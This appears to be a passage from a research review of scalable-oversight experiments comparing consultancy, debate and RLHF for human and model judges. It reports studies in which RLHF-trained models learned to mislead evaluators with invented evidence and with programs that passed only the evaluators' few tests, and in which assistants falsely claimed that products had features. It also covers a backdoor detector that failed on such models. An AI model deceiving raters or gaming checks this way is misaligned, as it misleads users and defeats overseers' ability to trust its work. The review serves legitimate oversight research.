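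The rule also depends on having consultants who can lie well. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while language models argued for the right output half the time and the wrong one the other half. After two pilots, the researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Half the arguments in a consultancy experiment are for wrong answers, and weak ones inflate judge accuracy, just as the consultants' admissions did in Khan and colleagues' trials.

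On the second question, Michael says he would not want to use consultancy with even odds to answer questions in practice, and that he never intended it for this. Someone who wanted a reliable answer would not tell an advisor to defend the wrong one half the time. The realistic alternative is a model that gives the answer it prefers, and Michael agrees that this would be a good baseline, provided that debate gets the same freedom. He can also imagine that training would close much of the gap between consultancy and debate, or that the two methods would end up making quite different errors. Experiments with preselected pairs of answers and even odds would not show either effect.

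Random assignment also removes a pressure that real supervisors face. A supervisor often knows which answer the model favors and may have good reason to believe that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues worry that this knowledge alone could bias people enough to make an oversight method less effective. In their experiment, talking to the model raised the average probability that participants assigned to its answer from 53% to 81%. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less. Under the 50/50 rule, the side a consultant argues for carries no information about which answer is right, so the experiment cannot detect this kind of deference.

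Michael suggests that even odds could arise in practice once a model is mostly reliable, because supervisors may then concentrate on the cases where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and an automatic check flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. If supervisors review only the 170 flagged answers, 47% of the answers they see are wrong. How well judges do at 50/50 is then directly relevant, although the 20 wrong answers that the check missed would go unreviewed.

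## How closely does consultancy resemble RLHF?

Michael and colleagues meant their consultancy baseline both to remove the opponent from a debate and to stand in for RLHF, which developers already use to shape language models. If consultancy resembles RLHF, the finding that debate outperformed consultancy suggests that debate could improve on current practice.

RLHF starts with people rating a model's outputs, often by reading two responses to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Because asking people to rate every response during training would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each response a score r. Developers commonly assume that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. Developers then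 adjust the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it, and how the reward model predicts the person will rate it. Establishing correctness may take several experts with no time limit. Ratings usually come from individuals in a hurry, who overlook subtle errors and tend to approve responses that are assertive, long or flattering. Developers want correct answers but train on predicted ratings, so training also reflects the raters' weaknesses.

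### When raters can't tell true from false

Consider a simple case in which raters either approve or reject each answer. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that raters approve, and d the share of wrong answers that they approve. These are the h and d that described how often judges believe honest and dishonest consultants. Then

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × d

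If raters can't tell true from false, h and d are equal and c drops out of the formula. A model that is always wrong then earns as much approval as one that is always right, and it can earn more only by becoming more convincing. Michael and colleagues likewise argue that RLHF would train models to sound truthful without necessarily making them truthful.

The problem remains when raters can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. With the rates from the human consultancies (h = 0.88 and d = 0.40), a model that is right 80% of the time gets 78% approval. If it becomes right 90% of the time, approval rises to 83%. RLHF would reward the model equally for staying at 80% accuracy and making its wrong answers more convincing, because raising d from 0.40 to 0.65 also brings approval to 83%.

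Consultancy experiments can probably tell us something about RLHF, because a consultancy judge's accuracy depends on h − d, the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. This is also how much approval a model gains, on average, by replacing a wrong answer with a right one. If d rises to 0.65, judge accuracy in consultancy falls from 74% to about 62%, and RLHF rewards right answers much less.

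### The worst-case claim

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both, a person has to evaluate the claims of a single, unreliable expert who knows more than they do. A consultant defending the wrong answer tries to deceive the judge because the experimenter told it to. Nobody gives a model this instruction in RLHF, but training for approval may lead to similar behaviour. Michael and colleagues see early signs of this in sycophancy, where a model repeats a user's opinions. They expect such problems to become more common and harder to detect as models know more and argue better.

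Kenton and colleagues describe the worst case differently, as RLHF in which human feedback can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Such feedback wouldn't train a model to prefer correct answers, so they have the consultant argue for both answers. Their description fits the consultant better than the judge, since consultancy judges can usually tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent.

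| | Consultancy | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the answer? | The experimenter, at random | The model |
| How often is it wrong? | Half the time | As often as the model makes mistakes |
| Where does dishonesty come from? | Instructions | Possibly from training for approval |
| Can the rater ask questions? | Usually | Usually not |
| How many outputs does the rater compare? | One at a time | Often two or more |
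| Does the model learn from the ratings? | Not in most studies | Yes |

Consultancy probably makes the expert less trustworthy than it would be in RLHF. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a source text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions involving images. It was therefore wrong 12% to 29% of the time, whereas consultancy makes the expert argue for the wrong answer 50% of the time.

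However, consultancy judges are often better placed than RLHF raters. The New York judges questioned human consultants for four rounds on average, while Wen and colleagues note that anonymous users who rate chatbots may spend only about a minute on each judgment. Consultancy judges also know that the consultant may be lying, which an RLHF rater may have no particular reason to suspect.

Even model judges may need training to doubt consultants enough. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before they trained it as a judge. They then fine-tuned it on human judgments from earlier debates and consultancies so that its confidence would reflect the fact that half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. Developers using RLHF on questions that people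 can't answer would not know the true error rate, so they could not make the same correction.

Random assignment can also make a consultant's errors easier to catch. It spreads false answers evenly over easy and hard questions, while a model that picks its own answers will tend to be wrong on the hard ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why their judges were worse at spotting a false answer when the consultant would have chosen it.

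Comparing two responses could help an RLHF rater if they defend different answers, because the rater can weigh one case against the other, which a consultancy judge can't do. If both defend the same wrong answer, comparing them may make no difference. The rater can only choose the better-written argument for that answer, and training will reinforce that argument.

### What prompting leaves untested

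In most consultancy studies, researchers tell a model to persuade the judge but never train it on the judge's decisions. The model can't learn by trial and error what the judge tends to miss, so these studies show how well it already argues rather than what it would learn to do. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results give little evidence about the behaviour that training in consultancy or debate would eventually produce, which they say is what matters.

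Prompted consultants may also be poor liars, because developers have trained them to be honest. A prompted consultant is therefore an odd stand-in for a model that RLHF has taught to mislead, since its earlier training discourages the deception that its instructions encourage. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with "helpful-only" models, which have not had this honesty training.

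Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to convince a model judge, and judge accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive. But the researchers assigned the answers, and each training example compared two speeches defending the same answer. So the consultants could learn how to argue but not which answer to choose, whereas RLHF affects both.

### Models that learned to mislead their raters

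Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to mislead people without anyone asking it to. They used QuALITY questions with two options. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model, to imitate the answers and arguments from the New York debate study, then trained it against a reward model. One version of the reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and another had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

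They ran a similar experiment on programming problems. In a pilot, they found that people checking programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, although problems had 34 tests on average.

For each task, people then evaluated 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. The 35 evaluators of story questions could see the story but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

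| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

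Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. On story questions, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance when the reward model had been trained on judgments of arguments. The last column is the counterpart of d. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

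The trained models became better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained models' incorrect programs were also harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, an incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

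Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

Wen and colleagues' last experiment suggests that instructed dishonesty may be a poor substitute for the kind that emerges in training. An earlier team had built a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues improved the detector, but it did little better than chance on their own models. Dishonest consultants also mislead because researchers told them to, so a method that catches them may not catch a model that RLHF has taught to mislead.

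### How far the evidence goes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that Wen and colleagues had cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of its average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether it had, because it did not receive the story at all.

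Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences. With the original set-up, they also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests the original result also depended on the model or the prompts.

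Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited time and information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these choices and that the human judges in earlier debate experiments had more help. They also found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun it or repeat the tests with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they think the measured effects are probably much too large.

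The two studies support Michael and colleagues' warning only for cases where the reward model could not check the arguments. In those cases RLHF rewarded plausible arguments, but it rewarded correct answers when the reward model could check them. Consultancy differs from both cases because the expert has read the story and the rater has not, and neither team trained a model under those conditions.

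*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer. In its simulated marketplace, an AI assistant helps a shopper who can see only the prices of three products. The assistant may also know their features, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers tested small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In each of the 3,600 scenarios, the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it.

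The share of responses claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the models believed from the probabilities they gave to different answers. They concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

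In this setting, RLHF produced false claims more than 50% of the time, the rate that consultancy imposes, at least when the truth would disappoint the user. Calling consultancy a worst case therefore does not guarantee that real training will be less bad. But the models were small, another language model classified their claims, and the training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. Chandna and colleagues stress that this kind of feedback differs from the ratings developers collect from annotators.

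*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) still cites Wen and colleagues' 2024 study among those showing that training on feedback and other influences can lead models to manipulate or be dishonest. The marketplace experiment supports this general concern, but Chandna and colleagues' findings make the 2024 figures weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes the problem.

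### Roger's closer match

Fabien Roger thinks a different form of consultancy resembles RLHF more closely. In an appendix to *Open consultancy*, he writes that letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be convincing is almost the same as the RLHF developers use to make models follow instructions. Both train a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. When a question calls for a justification, Roger argues, scoring an output highly is close to judging it convincing.

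He names two differences between consultancy and RLHF. The reward model in RLHF usually scores answers on more than whether they are convincing. It may also have memorised correct answers to similar questions from its training data, which it can use to choose between responses. This isn't possible in scalable oversight, which aims to answer questions that people don't know the answers to.

The second difference affects how well ordinary RLHF protects against convincing falsehoods. A reward model can penalise them if it can identify the right answer. Wen and colleagues' reward models had no access to the story, so their experiment largely removed this protection. RLHF that works well on questions with known answers therefore may not work as well on questions without them.

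Kenton and colleagues agree that the open version better represents the oversight that models may receive in training. But they didn't train their consultants either. They selected the sessions in which a consultant had happened to defend the answer it would have chosen, so their version resembles RLHF only in that the model argues for its own choice.

Roger's comparison describes how RLHF normally works, while Michael and colleagues describe how it might fail. Roger's version is the better match for estimating how accurate a supervisor would be with today's models, but ordinary consultancy is more useful for testing how well a supervisor can catch false answers.

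### One person and one model

Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a model, which is much more common than training. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. The person typically has one model's answer, can ask follow-up questions and may not know enough to check the whole argument.

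Consultancy is in some ways closer to a user's conversation with a deployed model than to RLHF, because the user can question the model and the model does not learn from the conversation as it happens. The main differences are that the deployed model picks its own answer and nobody has told it to defend a false one.

Zhang and colleagues propose that users should accept an answer only after it passes checks that the model can't influence. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, a check chosen at random will find the problem 5% of the time. After 45 such checks, the conflict has about a 10% chance of remaining undetected. The New York judges did something similar when they asked about passages chosen at random. However, a question about a story doesn't come with a list of requirements,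 so the judge can't calculate the chance of catching a lie.

More checks also give people more chances to make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the user rejects an answer as soon as it fails a check. If a user has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each check on a sound schedule, they will reject it about 36% of the time over 45 checks. The researchers simulated users with language models, so their results don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

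Everyday use can also feed into RLHF when developers train models on users' ratings. Chandna and colleagues say such training has already led production systems to mislead people, though they doubt the size of the effects Wen and colleagues measured.

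## What happens to the judge as the consultant becomes more persuasive?

RLHF rewards a model for convincing people, so it matters how judge accuracy changes as an advisor becomes more persuasive. Michael and colleagues (November 2023) compared skilled humans with GPT-4 as debaters and consultants. Khan and colleagues (February 2024) made language models progressively more persuasive and measured judge accuracy at each level. In both studies, judges tended to do worse as consultants improved and better as debaters improved, though the first study is too small to establish this on its own.

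### Human advisors and GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. The advisors were human in 250 sessions and GPT-4 in the other 163.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Information per round (bits) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
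| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Judges of human debates scored 84%, which was 8.5 points below the researchers' estimated maximum of 92.5%. The maximum was below 100% because the advisors thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong. Some judges were much better than others, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. With GPT-4 as the advisor, judges' scores in debate and consultancy were too close to tell apart.

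Information per round measures how far the judge's probability for the correct answer moved, with a move from 50% to certainty counting as one bit. Judges of human debates gained about a quarter of a bit in a typical session. Judges of human consultancies gained almost nothing in four rounds, because the confident errors that hurt their scores also cancelled out most of the information from their correct judgments.

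Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right at that level of confidence. The gap was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. When judges reported 90% confidence or more, they were overconfident in every condition. Below that, judges of human debates tended to be too cautious, while judges of human consultancies were still overconfident.

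### Good liars and bad liars

The consultancy averages don't show the difference described earlier between human and GPT-4 consultants. People lied well, while judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a false answer than when it defended a true one.

Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, has strong evidence that it is arguing for the wrong answer. When GPT-4 is honest, the judge never gets evidence that clear, so some doubt remains. GPT-4 was also generally a weaker advocate than people were. As a consultant, it quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

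The researchers concluded that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as advisors become more skilled. When human advisors replaced GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change is statistically significant. By a rough calculation, their standard errors are about 5 points for debate and 6 for consultancy. Debate went from two points behind consultancy to ten points ahead, but even that 12-point shift has a standard error of about 8 points, and a shift at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

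Besides the staggered data collection, another weakness of the comparison is that judges differed from one another far more in GPT-4 consultancies than in the other conditions, so the 80% depends heavily on who was judging. However, judgments about the same story varied about as much as judgments overall, so a few easy or hard stories are unlikely to have produced the results.

The biggest problem with comparing people and GPT-4 is that they differ in many ways besides persuasiveness, such as how often they repeat quotations. A better test would make one model more persuasive in steps and leave everything else unchanged. Khan and colleagues came close to this.

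### Making a model more persuasive

They used two techniques, neither of which retrains the model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of its argument and a separate preference model picks the most persuasive. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story and so read each version much as the judge would. It scored each version by the probability it gave to the answer that version defended. The best version is likely to be more persuasive when there are more to choose from, but GPT-4-Turbo's gains as a debater levelled off after 16 versions.

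In critique-and-refinement, a model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft. The preference model picks the most helpful one, and the advisor rewrites the draft in response. This also made advisors more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N sampling did. Dishonest advisors sometimes received criticisms they could not answer and ended up conceding.

Khan and colleagues measured a consultant's persuasiveness by its win rate, the share of sessions in which the judge picks the consultant's answer. They averaged this over sessions in which the consultant defended the correct answer and sessions in which it defended the wrong one. Calculating a win rate doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so a developer could use it to improve a model on questions nobody can answer. That is why it matters whether a higher win rate makes judges more or less accurate.

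For debaters, they used Elo ratings, a system designed for chess that estimates skill from results against different opponents. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The researchers rated 20 debaters, built from four language models with various amounts of sampling and criticism, in a tournament on 291 questions. They set the rating of Claude 2.1 without either technique at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, which means it should beat the unassisted Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and measured judge accuracy.

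### What the judges scored in 2024

For the main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling as both debater and consultant.

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people. This is a much larger sample than in 2023, but it covers only 47 questions, so one unusual question could affect many judgments. The 60% for people judging alone comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, which makes it a rougher guide to how much the advisors helped than the other two figures.

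Consultancy barely improved model judges' accuracy. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, 44.5 points more than a judge working alone. Debate closed about 60% of that gap and consultancy about 13%. By the earlier formula, the 54% score with consultancy means that model judges believed honest consultants only eight points more often than dishonest ones, compared with 56 points for human judges.

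Part of the gap between human and model judges may come from how the researchers selected the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the main model judge, so the selection favored consultant arguments that would persuade the model judge rather than people. The researchers selected debaters' arguments the same way, but the model judge still scored 76% on debates, probably because the selection helped both sides.

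More capable model judges did clearly better in debates but barely improved in consultancies. Khan and colleagues also asked a judge for several verdicts on the same transcript and took the majority. This raised debate accuracy by 4 points and lowered consultancy accuracy by up to half a point. Voting corrects careless mistakes, but a misleading transcript will probably lead the judge to the same wrong verdict each time.

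Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy in debates than in consultancies. When the researchers kept only the human judgments of static debates made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. Judges in consultancies were less accurate at every threshold the researchers tried. Model judges were especially overconfident in consultancies, where even their most confident judgments were often wrong.

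### Evidence the judge never sees

Both teams read the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per session.

| Cause of the wrong judgment | Consultancy, 2023 | Consultancy, 2024 | Debate, 2023 | Debate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Honest advisor used the evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
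| Judge missed something clear in the transcript | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 3% | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | – | – | 21% | 26% |

The 2023 percentages are based on only about 25 wrongly judged consultancies and 24 wrongly judged debates, so the 52% is about 13 sessions. The 2024 percentages are more reliable because they cover 161 wrong judgments in total. Each method's main cause of error was the same in both studies.

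Khan and colleagues explain that the judge's questions so often fail because an honest consultant, like a dishonest one, produces no contrary evidence if the story contains none. A judge who receives none therefore can't tell whether the consultant is honest. Similarly, the New York judges found human consultancies considerably harder to judge than debates because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding part of the story.

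Michael and colleagues argue that more skilled honest debaters would make fewer of the mistakes that lose them debates, while more skilled consultants would hide evidence more effectively. However, they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the error counts alone can't show that debate would become more accurate.

### How accuracy changes with the win rate

Khan and colleagues tested consultants with different amounts of sampling and criticism, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Consultants won more often as the number of sampled arguments rose, but those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, so judge accuracy fell. In debate, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew with the debaters' ratings, and judge accuracy rose.

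Some simple algebra shows why consultancy is vulnerable to this. Let w be the consultant's win rate, and let h and d again be the shares of honest and dishonest consultants that the judge believes. Half the consultants are honest, so w = ½(h + d). Combining this with the formula for accuracy, ½ + ½(h − d), gives

accuracy = ½ + h − w

Since h can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w. If a consultant wins 75% of its sessions, the judge can be right at most 75% of the time. If it always wins, the judge is right 50% of the time. Debate has no such ceiling because when two copies of the same model debate, one always wins, so their average win rate is 50% however persuasive the model becomes.

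Khan and colleagues included an added point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they drew their trend line, so the line has to slope downwards towards it. The line is therefore a poor guide to how steeply accuracy fell among the consultants they tested. The fall is still a real finding, because accuracy could have risen if honest consultants had gained more persuasiveness than dishonest ones.

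The 2023 figures show the same pattern with actual numbers, although the change there is from GPT-4 to people.

| | Believed when honest | Believed when dishonest | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 consultants | 74% | 13% | about 44% | 80% |
| Human consultants | 88% | 40% | 64% | 74% |

Human consultants were more persuasive than GPT-4 by 14 points when honest and 27 points when dishonest. Judge accuracy fell by half the difference between these gains, or about 6 points. Honest consultants had less room to improve because judges already believed three-quarters of GPT-4's honest arguments. A perfectly persuasive honest consultant could have gained only 26 points, while a dishonest one could have gained 87.

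Khan and colleagues also tested less persuasive advisors on people, using 519 judgments of 32 new questions. Human judges were less inclined to believe these consultants than the GPT-4-Turbo ones. The judges were also less accurate when the weaker models debated, which matches the trend with model judges. But the two weaker models produced very similar results with people, although their ratings from model judges were 139 points apart. The researchers concluded that different things persuade people and language models. A consultant that becomes more persuasive to a model judge may therefore not become equally persuasive to a person.

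### Why an opponent changes the effect of skill

A more skilled consultant can find better evidence, explain it more clearly and anticipate the judge's doubts. These skills help a dishonest consultant more than an honest one, because the judge would probably have believed the honest consultant anyway, while a false answer needs carefully selected quotations and a plausible account of what they mean. Nobody in the session has both the knowledge and the incentive to point out what the consultant has left out.

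In a debate, the honest debater can use extra skill to find the passage that the other side left out. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used longer quotations from the story and were less likely to invent them. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the advisors' own words, model judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Accuracy was much higher with only quotations than with the usual mixture of quotations and argument. Dishonest advisors therefore seem to gain most from the parts of the transcript that the judge can't check.

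If this explanation is right, a consultant's persuasiveness should do less harm when the judge can verify more of the consultant's claims, and more harm when the consultant can choose a few favourable facts from a large body of expert knowledge.

### Is this only a sign of honesty training?

Accuracy might instead have fallen because the dishonest consultants recovered an ability to deceive that honesty training had suppressed. Khan and colleagues suggest that their techniques may have helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones by letting them try deceptive approaches that the model would not normally use.

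Some evidence from the debates supports this. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of an argument, the preference model's scores varied much more for wrong answers than for right ones. Choosing the best version helps more when the scores vary more. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread would double the gain. The researchers think best-of-N sampling worked mainly by discarding the many unpersuasive arguments for wrong answers. Some of those were probably outright concessions.

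Honesty training probably accounts for some of the fall in judge accuracy, because the trend looks steeper if the early consultants were artificially bad liars. It would also explain why consultancy looked relatively good with less optimised models, and why GPT-4's lies were so easy to catch in 2023. Michael and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own results.

But honesty training can't be the whole explanation. The human consultants of 2023 had no such training and were better at lying than GPT-4, and judges did worse with them in consultancies. The same models also argued in the 2024 debates, so if optimisation only made them better at lying, it should have lowered accuracy there too. Accuracy rose instead, which suggests that having an opponent made the difference.

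Honesty training could also make debate look better than it is. A dishonest debater loses more often when it argues half-heartedly, and both teams recognise that their results may not hold for models that are good at deception. Michael and colleagues warn against training debaters only from models already trained to be honest. Successful lying strategies might then first appear in much more capable models, before honest debaters had learned to answer them.

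Debate's improvement with debater skill is less certain than the 2024 results alone suggest. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to persuade a model judge on QuALITY questions. The judge read one argument for each answer, and neither argument replied to the other. Training raised the debaters' ratings, and training the judge on known answers at the same time raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments scored about 67%. But judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models of the time had limited abilities.

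The update reports no consultancy condition, so we can't tell from it whether a single trained advisor would have made the judge worse. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that in his group's later training experiments, debate was the only method in which stronger advisors significantly improved judge accuracy. Consultancy results vary more. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, while in those training experiments it did not improve. No study here found that judges became more accurate as a lone consultant became more persuasive.

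### Persuasive models since 2024

The New York study used people to stand in for more persuasive future systems, but by 2026 language models had become more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, talked to an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

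The AI systems shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers and 4.6 points further than 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, these debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive.

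The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and appeared almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

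People were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The setup resembles consultancy, in which a single persuader faces someone who can't easily check what it says. The results suggest that a persuader can become more skilled without becoming more accurate.

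In the last experiment, an AI system and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The models' advantage therefore extends from stated opinions to real money, but the experiment still measures only how far people moved in the direction the persuader wanted.

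The study can't provide a figure for judge accuracy because most of the conversations concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, so there was no correct answer. Nobody asked the participants to work out whether their partner was defending a false position, and they had no quotations that software had marked as genuine. A consultancy judge knows that half of all consultants are on the wrong side, and so would probably be more suspicious than these participants.

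The findings also suggest that length limits in consultancy experiments matter more than they seemed to in 2023. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, in about 6.5 replies of 294 words each. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 900 words in total, which would restrict the main source of a modern model's persuasiveness. Without a limit, a consultant could make many more claims than a judge has time to question, although each additional claim would also give the judge another chance to catch a contradiction.

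Honesty training makes it uncertain whether a model that argues well on policy questions would also argue well for a wrong answer about a story, because arguing for one side of a policy question doesn't require a model to say anything it believes is false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models' claims varied widely, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. This shows that persuasive models do make false claims, but not how well they would defend a falsehood that the experimenter had assigned to them.

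## Is a judge better off with one consultant than with none?

Debate usually beats consultancy, but a judge might still do best with no advisor at all. To find out whether a consultant helps, researchers compare consultancy with the judge working alone. In Khan and colleagues' story experiments, a consultant raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for human judges and by 6 for language models. Those judges could answer few of the questions reliably without help, so bad advice could lower their accuracy only a little. A judge who already knows many of the answers risks more, since half of all consultants argue for the wrong one.

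### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues compared the judge alone, consultancy and debate on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. They reduced every question to one correct and one wrong answer and used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the advisor. On three of the datasets, only the advisor could read a text that helped answer the question. These were questions about the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and graduate-level science questions whose hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer.

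On five "closed" tasks, the advisor and the judge saw the same question, so any advantage the advisor had could only come from knowledge or reasoning. These tasks covered school and college subjects, arithmetic word problems, formal logic, popular misconceptions, and the graduate-level science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions about images that both could see.

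Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, although the difference on image questions was not clearly significant. Debate's advantage over the judge working alone was much less consistent.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, hidden text | Debate compared with judge alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
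| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the advisor) | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, and its accuracy on the image task did not differ significantly between judging debates and answering alone (p = 0.11). On the hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

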